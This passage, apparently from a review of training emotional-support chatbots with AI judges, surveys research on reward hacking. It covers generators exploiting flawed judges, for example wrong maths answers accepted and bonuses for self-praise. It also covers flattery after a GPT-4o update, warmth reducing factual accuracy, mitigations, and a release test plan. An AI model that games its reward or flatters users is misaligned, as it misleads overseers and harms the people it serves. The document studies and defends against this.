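A missing facet causes harm even if the judge scores every existing facet perfectly. None of Muffin's facets covers honesty, so a chatbot isn't penalized for inventing personal experiences. No test of the judge's accuracy would reveal this problem, because the fault lies in the choice of facets.

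### Real quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when training continues against an imperfect judge. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained generators against the smaller judges and tracked the scores from both the smaller judges and the 6-billion-parameter model.

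The smaller judges' scores kept rising. The real score rose at first and then fell, following this curve in reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constant *α* reflects the early gains, and *β* reflects how strongly the judge's flaws reduce quality. Under this formula, the real score peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup> and falls back to its pre-training level at about 2.7 times that distance.

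Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies that differ from those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The bias can therefore grow as the generator's replies change.

Larger judges had a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training but reached its peak at about the same distance, though the team tried only two generator sizes.

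Training without a separate reward model, as in DPO, carries the same risk. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Planted biases on health questions

Unlike Gao and colleagues, whose judges had whatever flaws they learned in training, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known flaws in theirs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and had a 27-billion-parameter judge score its answers. A second copy of the judge checked each answer for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it found the feature. They measured quality by the score without this bonus.

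The table shows the results on health questions. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

| Bonus for | Exploitation begins at step | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Good wishes | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The bonus for good wishes removed nearly all the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training. A bonus for a particular format had no such effect on health questions, and neither did the bonus for good wishes on a set of general instructions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced the rewarded features in those two cases, so it rarely received the bonus.

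The generator also finds the bonus for a feature sooner when that feature accompanies good answers, because the two are rewarded together. In the first 60 steps, good wishes appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. If this holds for emotional support, a bias towards warm phrases should take effect early, because good supporters use them too.

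### Judges of school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used existing judges with their natural flaws on a task where real quality is easy to check. Wang trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with GRPO to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was a fixed judge's confidence that the solution was right. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer.

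The table shows the smaller generator with seven judges, from before training to step 150. Discrimination is the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Acceptance and accuracy come from 200 problems that the generator hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Discrimination | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
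| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |

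Depth of exploitation is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts by late in training, divided by the largest possible increase. The Qwen 3B judge went from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, a rise of 59 points out of a possible 73, or about four fifths.

Anyone who relied on the judges' scores would have picked the worst generators. The two generators whose answers the judges always accepted got 2% and 9% of the problems right, and the one whose answers they accepted least often was the most accurate.

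The accepted errors were ordinary mistakes, not strange strings of symbols. In one case, the larger generator had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It got every step right except the last, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and even the 7B judge accepted the solution.

#### The control with correct answers

Accuracy might also have stayed flat because this training recipe doesn't work with any reward, so Wang repeated it with a reward for answers that were actually correct. On 500 problems, the larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 9.6. Under its five judges, that generator never gained more than 3.7 points on average at any check, and under the weaker judges it ended well below where it started. The judges were therefore the cause of this generator's poor results.

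The smaller generator gained only 2.2 points from the correct-answer reward, which could be chance, so we can't conclude much about the 7B judge from the generator's failure to improve under it. The drops in accuracy under the weaker judges are better evidence about those judges, because the generator's accuracy at step 150 was still 0.32 with the correct-answer reward.

The training logs would have been misleading. With most judges, accuracy on the training problems rose at first, in some cases by more than 20 points. But during training the generator picks words at random according to their probabilities. In the cases Wang checked, these random answers were mostly becoming more like the generator's most probable answers, which had hardly improved.

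#### Better judges, shallower exploitation

Across the 12 pairings of judge and generator, judges with better discrimination were exploited less. The rank correlation was -0.69, though with so few pairings it could plausibly be anywhere from -0.94 to -0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge did better. Size predicted performance poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

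Using a judge much larger than the generator wasn't enough to prevent exploitation. The 3B judge was six times the size of the smaller generator, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of the larger one. Yet exploitation reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the size gap from that of the judge's own ability.

#### How far this applies to empathy

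These results show that training can exploit an ordinary judge within a few dozen steps. They can't be used to predict how quickly or how badly a judge of empathy would be exploited. The generators were very small, each pairing had two to four runs, and nothing in the reward kept the generator close to the original model. The judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and none was trained specifically for the task. Muffin's judge was, but that may not make it harder to exploit. Wang cites other work in which accurate mathematics judges could still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning.

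The tasks also differ in a more basic way, because a reply that merely sounds caring may still comfort someone, while a wrong sum that looks right is worthless. The gap between appearance and quality is therefore probably smaller in emotional support, but it is harder to measure. Expert agreement on empathy is only 0.58, so a fall in quality like the one under the 3B judge could easily go unnoticed.

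### Stock replies in support chatbots

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that which error is exploited first during training depends on how often the generator makes it as well as how often the judge accepts it. Stock sympathy is a likely candidate because chatbots write it very often and judges tend to overrate it.

The plain version of BlenderBot, the chatbot that kept claiming to have "experienced something similar", shows how easily this can happen. It has no component for communication skills, yet before Muffin's training the judge passed 90.4% of its replies on skill, compared with 88.5% for KEMI and 88.9% for the version of BlenderBot that chooses a support strategy. Muffin's training didn't cause the habit of making these claims, but there was no reason to expect the training to remove it. Afterwards the pass rate was 92.8%. Wang and colleagues don't report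 whether the claims became more or less common.

The paper points out that a conversation full of self-disclosure may not be supportive. The judge couldn't have detected this, because no facet measures variety across a conversation.

The formulaic reassurance in *RLVER* is a less clear case. Generators that didn't write out their thoughts settled on safe phrases, though the paper doesn't count them. These generators still scored far higher than the original model, so the simulated user must have rewarded such replies fairly well. That could be reward hacking, but the original model did so badly that generic reassurance may have been a real improvement.

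Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their method resists reward hacking. They varied the simulated users so that no single preference would dominate, and they checked that higher scores didn't simply come from longer replies, though this rules out only one shortcut. Their evidence that the generators' advice and empathy became more effective relies on changes in the simulated user's mood score, so if the simulator scores reassurance too highly, the evidence has the same bias.

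### When a new reward weakens an old one

A reward that works well can stop working when developers add others to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

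Adding the signals together is enough to produce this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours honesty. On a new signal based on user ratings, they score 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are now 1.3 and 1.5, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI didn't publish its scores or weights.

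The company released the model after the standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The case is relevant to any system with several facets, because adding one changes the influence of the others. A new facet that rewards what users like is especially risky in emotional support, where agreeing with someone is often the easiest way to please them.

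### Staying close to the original model

One common safeguard subtracts a penalty when the generator moves away from the original model:

$$R' = R - \eta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The constant *η* sets the size of the penalty. If a reply has become 100 times as probable as it was, it loses about 0.05 points with an *η* of 0.01 and 0.92 points with an *η* of 0.2. Training can still change how the generator replies, but only if the judge's score rises enough to offset the penalty.

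Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any distance from the original model, real quality was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, prevented the decline with the penalty alone, but only with an *η* of 0.2, and the generator ended up considerably worse than it could have been.

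The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so it also protects the original model's faults. BlenderBot made false claims about its experiences before any of this training, and keeping it close to its original behaviour would preserve them.

### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a reply that one overrates may not get an inflated score from the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

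Suppose five judges give one reply scores of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another 2.5. The first reply has the higher average, 2.6 to 2.5. The second ranks higher if replies are compared by their lowest score, 2.5 to 2, or by the average minus half the variance, 2.5 to about 1.9.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator against much smaller reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter model to supply the real score. They also ran versions with a quarter of the training labels reversed to imitate disagreement between human raters. With reinforcement learning, using the reward models' lowest score and penalizing their disagreement both reduced the late decline in quality but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small distance penalty (*η* = 0.01) prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance.

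Five judges make roughly five times as many verdicts as one, which is expensive when each facet already needs its own request. The larger problem is shared bias. Coste and colleagues' reward models had the same training data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples. Combining such models helps with accidental errors, but not with errors that all five learned from the data. Judges from different companies may not be independent. The three commercial models in Keeman and Keeman's study all overrated hollow warmth, so even the lowest of their scores would be too high.

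Some evidence supports using judges from different model families. Wang had a Llama judge re-score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges in training. On the scale from the table above, exploitation of the Llama judge was at most 0.36. But these generators had never trained against Llama. If both judges had contributed to the reward, the generators might have learned to make errors that fool both.

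### A ceiling on each facet's reward

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training should stop rewarding higher scores once they no longer track quality. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method, researchers first train a generator to get the highest score it can and have a more trusted judge rate it along the way. The generator's score when the trusted rating peaks becomes the ceiling. In the real training run, they train the generator to reach that score while keeping it as close as possible to the original model.

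For a support chatbot, each facet would have its own ceiling. If experts' ratings improved until the judge's average empathy score reached 4.2 out of 5 and then declined, the ceiling would be 4.2, and further warmth would earn no extra reward. Muffin's pass mark already has a similar effect, because a reply that passes for empathy gets no extra reward for being warmer.

There is little evidence for applying this method to facets. The original work used several rewards based on fixed rules, and the 2025 version used a single learned reward model, so neither tested ceilings on several learned rewards together. Finding the ceiling also takes several complete training runs with trusted ratings throughout, and in emotional support those ratings would ideally come from people. The ceiling may need replacing whenever the judge or generator changes.

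### Hiding some criteria at each step

A generator can exploit a criterion more easily if every training step rewards it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore hide a random share of the criteria at each step. The judge scores all replies to the same message on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, also scored the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

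| Training | Highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without hiding. This makes sense because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion is still rewarded whenever that criterion is visible, so hiding mainly makes the reward less reliable.

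The method needs no extra verdicts, but most results come from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, which had two runs with half the criteria hidden. They averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run with all criteria. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs exceeds the 2-point gain for the larger medical model, but is well below the 7-point gain on science.

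Hiding criteria works less well when they overlap, because any that stay visible keep rewarding the same behaviour. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which raises this to 50%, and they report better results in every setting. However, the 2.8-point gain they report on medical questions with the 4-billion-parameter model comes from comparing only the later run of each version. In the earlier runs, hiding criteria separately did better by 1.1 points.

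Muffin couldn't use the method as it stands, because the method always leaves at least three criteria visible and Muffin has only three facets. The method suits long lists, such as the medical ones, which averaged about 30 criteria. With a few broad facets, hiding coherence for even one step would let the generator earn a full reward for sympathy unrelated to the conversation.

### Stopping early

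In those experiments, stopping training at the right moment would have worked at least as well as hiding criteria. The highest scores were similar with and without hiding, and all of them were above the later averages. On medical questions, the model trained with every criterion visible peaked around step 240, then got worse over the next 360 steps while the judge's score kept rising.

Neither the judge's own score nor the training loss shows when to stop training. When Muffin's loss levelled off, it showed that the chatbot had learned the judge's labels, but its replies could still have been improving. Gao and colleagues' curve can set the limit in advance only if someone has already measured *α* and *β* for a similar judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier researchers mostly took the judge as given and didn't study how much training its preference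 data can support.

Signs that a model is exploiting its judge may appear in its replies before quality has fallen far. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late replies in the training logs and looks for new patterns in the high-scoring ones. It detected the start of exploitation in all six runs where the model learned to exploit a planted bias, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, but real judges have several.

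For a support chatbot, the most direct approach is to save the generator at regular intervals, have experts rate a sample from each version, and keep the best one. This takes expert time, and a small sample may still lead to a poor choice. The chosen version also misses whatever the generator could have learned later from a better judge.

### Collecting fresh labels

Researchers can also label some of the generator's new replies and retrain the judge on them before continuing to train the generator, to keep the judge accurate as the replies change.

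Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new judge for each round, real quality is higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much improvement as a single judge at the distance where the single judge would have reached its peak. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. The formula also leaves *α* unchanged, so fresh labels wouldn't recover the improvement lost to random errors.

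Labelling takes the most effort. Gao and colleagues' judges learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. Muffin's raters took about 40 seconds per comparison, so labelling 2,000 would take one person about 22 hours in every round, though updating an existing judge may require fewer comparisons. The labels also have to come from people who don't share the judge's bias, because crowdworkers who find a dismissive remark validating would teach each new judge the same mistake.

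Fresh labels can also reveal a missing facet if the raters give an overall rating as well as a score for each facet. When the overall ratings fall while the raters' facet scores hold steady, the replies are getting worse in a way the facets don't cover.

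## Testing whether the trained model is better

A rise in the judge's score can mean that the replies improved, or that the model learned to produce replies the judge mistakenly scores highly. Telling these apart requires tests that are less connected to the training. The table lists tests from the most connected to the least.

| Test | Can show that | Can't show that |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | the generator moved in the rewarded direction | the replies are better |
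| Word overlap with human replies | the generator still writes like the supporters in its dataset | a reply in different words is worse |
| Held-out judges | the gain doesn't depend on one judge | the judges have no mistakes in common |
| Blind comparison by people | readers prefer the new replies | the replies help the person who gets them |
| Effects on people in use | people feel or cope better afterwards | a particular facet made the difference |

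### Muffin's own tests

According to Muffin's judge, all five chatbots improved. BlenderBot-Joint's share of passing replies rose from 61.5% to 64.8%, and the other four gained between 1.4 and 6.4 points. This evidence is partly circular because, although the test conversations were new, the same judge had labelled the training replies. If the judge wrongly passes a stock phrase, and training puts that phrase into 3 of every 100 replies that would otherwise have failed, the pass rate rises by 3 points without any reply getting better. That is almost BlenderBot-Joint's whole gain. Wang and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but a significance test can't detect consistent errors by the judge.

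Word-overlap measures don't use the judge. Across eight measures and five chatbots, 37 of 40 scores rose after training, though many barely changed. MultiESC's BLEU-1 rose from 21.79 to 21.83 and KEMI's from 19.85 to 20.01. BlenderBot-Joint had the largest BLEU-1 gain, from 18.77 to 20.59, still below MultiESC's score before the feedback training.

These measures aren't fully independent of the training either, because Muffin's loss includes more fine-tuning on human supporters' replies. That could raise overlap regardless of the judge's labels. The closest control is the version trained on skill labels alone, which had the same extra fine-tuning but few bad replies to learn from. Its BLEU-1 was 18.68, slightly below the base model's, so extra fine-tuning probably doesn't explain BlenderBot-Joint's gain.

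For the human test, Wang and colleagues picked three chatbots that had done well in the automatic evaluation, so the results may overstate the method's benefit. They drew 100 examples for each chatbot. Four raters compared replies from before and after training, judging fluency, identification of the problem, comforting, suggestions and overall helpfulness, with ties allowed. The raters preferred the trained versions on all five, though only slightly on fluency, where ties were common.

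The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.39. This version of kappa, for more than two raters, compares how often pairs of raters gave the same answer with how often they would have by chance. If 45% of all votes went to the trained chatbot, 25% to the original and 30% to a tie, two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 35.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.39 would then mean that real pairs of raters agreed about 61% of the time.

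Agreement this low makes any single verdict unreliable, but averaging many verdicts still helps. If 0.39 also describes how strongly the four votes on one example correlate, the 400 votes per chatbot carry about as much information as 184 independent votes. A share of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Three judges and three tasks

Huang and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, with judges from three companies. They tested several methods on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B:

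- PERM, which rewards single replies on three facets of empathy
- RLVER, which rewards a simulated user's final mood
- MICA, which rewards progress at each turn
- CARE, their own method, which changes the criteria as the conversation develops.

SentientBench and *EMPA* use simulated users, while EQBench3 combines role-play with written analysis of conversations. Each score below is an average over three runs. CARE is the version built on RLVER's training setup.

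| Test | Judge | Untrained | PERM | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 9.6 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 9.3 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
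| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| *EMPA* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 17.2 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| *EMPA* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| *EMPA* | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Scores from different judges aren't comparable. GPT-5.5 gave the untrained model a higher score on SentientBench than DeepSeek did (31.9 against 9.1), but it also gave fewer scores near either end of the scale. RLVER averaged 65.0 under GPT-5.5 with no fully successful conversations, and 46.5 under DeepSeek with 22% successes and 30% failures. Improvement is therefore best measured as the gain over the untrained model under the same judge.

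RLVER beats the untrained model on SentientBench with all three judges, by 37, 46 and 33 points. On EQBench3, though, its scores differ from the untrained model's by only 1.7, 0.5 and -0.1 points, all within the variation between runs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in their paper on PERM, where RLVER scored 61.8 on EQBench3 and the untrained model scored 60.1. Even on *EMPA*, RLVER did better than the untrained model with only one judge, DeepSeek, by 11 points, and scored slightly below it with the other two. SentientBench uses the kind of simulated user that RLVER trained with, so RLVER seems to have mostly learned how to satisfy that kind of user.

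RLVER's own paper contains a hint of this. Wang, Ma and colleagues reported that their trained model gained 66 points on emotional conversations, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user in both training and testing. The trained model gained 24 points when the simulated users wanted to chat about everyday things.

PERM has the opposite pattern. It gained 6.5, 3.7 and 2.8 points on EQBench3, and its own paper also reported 6.5. With simulated users, its scores hardly changed under DeepSeek and Gemini. Under GPT-5.5 it scored below the untrained model on both tests, by 4.6 points on SentientBench and 5.7 on *EMPA*. The *EMPA* drop could be chance, because both scores had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points between runs, but the SentientBench drop is too large to be chance. PERM trains on single replies, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation.

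The two kinds of change aren't entirely separate. On SentientBench, the simulated user's next message depends on the current mood score, so changing the judge can also change the conversation.

CARE came first under every judge on SentientBench and *EMPA*, and its two versions took the top two places on EQBench3. Bias from using DeepSeek models in both training and testing is unlikely to explain these results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the replies in CARE's training and a larger DeepSeek model was one of the test judges, but CARE's lead over MICA on *EMPA* was bigger with Gemini as the judge (55 points) than with DeepSeek (44). A more likely reason for such large leads is that *EMPA* measures cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the same three facets that CARE rewards. On EQBench3, which uses different measures, the lead was between 2.6 and 7.7 points.

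An overall score can also hide gains in some facets and losses in others. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, CARE raised the EQBench3 total from 32.1 to 37.7, while the score for warmth fell from 9.7 to 7.8 out of 20. That drop is visible only in the separate scores, and it may even be an improvement, because chatbots are often too warm.

The benefit shrinks as the starting model gets better. On EQBench3 with DeepSeek as the judge, CARE added 6.6 points to Qwen3-8B, 5.1 to the 14-billion-parameter version and 2.9 to the 32-billion one. The trained 32-billion model scored 76.4, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 without CARE. Anyone deciding whether to train a support model should therefore include a stronger general model in the comparison.

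### What people preferred

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose the best of three unlabelled replies, from CARE, MICA and RLVER. Each person saw 30 conversations from a pool of 50. After the team removed 15 ties, 435 choices remained:

| Model | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 224 | 51.5% |
| RLVER | 107 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 104 | 23.9% |

CARE's lead is too large to be due to chance. Even if votes on the same conversation were as closely related as they may have been in Muffin's test, CARE's share would have a margin of error of only about 9 points. But the untrained model wasn't among the choices, so the result can't establish that any of the three methods improved on it.

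People chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although all three judges had scored MICA 18 to 32 points higher on SentientBench. The two tests measure different things, since the raters chose between single replies and the judges scored whole conversations. Still, a big lead with simulated users is poor evidence about which replies readers will like.

Nearly all these results come from teams testing their own methods. Huang and colleagues ran both the three-judge comparison and the human test, and they used their own reproduction of MICA, which may be weaker than the original. Findings that a competing team has repeated, such as PERM's gain on EQBench3, deserve more weight.

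Readers' preferences also don't show whether a reply helps the person it is for. The published tests of Muffin, PERM, RLVER and CARE don't follow people in distress who used the trained chatbot. Such a test could start with ESConv's measure, in which people rate the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after a conversation. If people are randomly assigned to the trained or the original chatbot, a difference between the groups in how far the ratings fall is evidence about the training. A second rating some days later would help too, since flattery can also make someone feel better briefly.

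### Warmth and factual errors

Empathy, skill and coherence don't cover whether a reply is true. The best-known evidence that this matters is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

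Both versions of each model answered 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks. The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.) The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

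| The question came with | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy. It got worse under conditions that are common in emotional support, where people are often sad and sometimes wrong about their situation.

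Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' shorter answers didn't explain the problem either, since adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

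Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the proper control is training on the original replies, unchanged. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original or the warm replies. On the three tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. They conclude that the damage comes from training on conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

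This is a strong objection for small models. It's weaker for large ones, because the cold-style control used only models with at least 32 billion parameters, and those still performed well. The original replies also came from an early ChatGPT, so imitating them may itself do harm.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues fits their title less well. GPT-4o answered 4,803 prompts that resembled the test questions, once in a warm tone throughout and once in a tone chosen for the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Training on either set of answers did much less damage to general knowledge. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions scored lower for honesty in all three cases, with 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51% and 62% for the versions trained on varied tones. The test has only 125 questions,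 so the last difference could be due to chance. The examples with a firm tone may also have taught the models to resist pressure, so tone alone may not explain the results.

The sycophancy results are weak evidence about whether training made the models more sycophantic, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time and had little room to get worse.

Both papers mostly study models trained to imitate warm replies, whereas the methods in this field reward empathy. Shi and colleagues ran one small reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded empathy, using Qwen2.5-7B. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This was a single run with a single reward, but it's the closest match to what PERM or CARE does, and its results are in the same direction as those of the *Nature* study.

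### Repetition, crises and general ability

A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect repetition across replies. Zhan and colleagues labelled the tactics in supporters' messages, such as validating a feeling or giving advice. Language models reused a tactic in their next message 50% to 56% of the time, nearly twice as often as human supporters did. The researchers then trained two small models with one reward for empathy and another for using tactics that were absent from the previous turns. Empathy scores rose by an average of 25.3% over the untrained models, and repetition fell by 26.3% for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model. In this experiment, training with both rewards led to higher empathy scores and less repetition than training on empathy alone.

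Crisis safety needs its own test because refusing a harmful request is a different task from noticing that someone is in danger. The warm models in the *Nature* study refused harmful requests as often as the originals, but this doesn't show that they notice danger equally well. Muffin is at particular risk of missing danger because its skill facet treats warnings as failures. A model can also wrongly assume a crisis. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

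General ability seems to hold up well. CARE raised scores on a programming test by an average of 5.8 points across four models. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and scores for following instructions rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. RLVER's best model lost 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.8 on following instructions, and gained 1.3 on programming. These checks are easy to run and worth doing, but they wouldn't have revealed the problem with warmth. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but made more factual errors in conversation.

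### A test plan

A team should compare the trained model with at least three others: the original model, a version trained on the same conversations without the empathy reward, and a stronger general model with a good prompt. The sizes below apply to each comparison. The limits are judgment calls, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

| Test | Size | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
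| Two held-out judges, on a task unlike the training | 3 training runs | either judge scores the trained model below the original |
| Facts: plain, with sadness, with a mistaken belief, with both | 1,000 questions in each form | errors rise by more than 2.5 points in any form |
| Crisis messages, with clinicians reading the replies | 300 messages | any reply is dangerous |
| Distressed messages without a crisis | 300 messages | needless referrals to crisis services become more common |
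| Variety | 200 conversations of at least 8 turns | the model repeats tactics more often than the original |
| Blind comparison by people | 400 messages, 3 raters each | the trained model doesn't clearly beat the original |
| Trial with real users | 175 people per group | distress falls less than with the original, then or a week later |

With 400 messages, the human comparison has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points and would detect a true win rate of 57% four times out of five. Rating those messages would take about 13 hours at the pace of Muffin's raters. For the factual questions, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points if one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of them. If 300 crisis messages produced no dangerous replies, the true rate of such replies would probably be below 1%, which may still be too high for a service with many users. The trial could detect a difference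 of 0.3 points on ESConv's five-point scale, assuming that people's changes in distress have a standard deviation of about 1 point.

The team runs the trial last, and only if the model has passed every other test. Someone is present during the trial who can step into a conversation. If the model fails a test and the team retrains it, the next round of testing needs new messages, because a model retrained until it passes on the old ones may have learned little beyond how to answer them.
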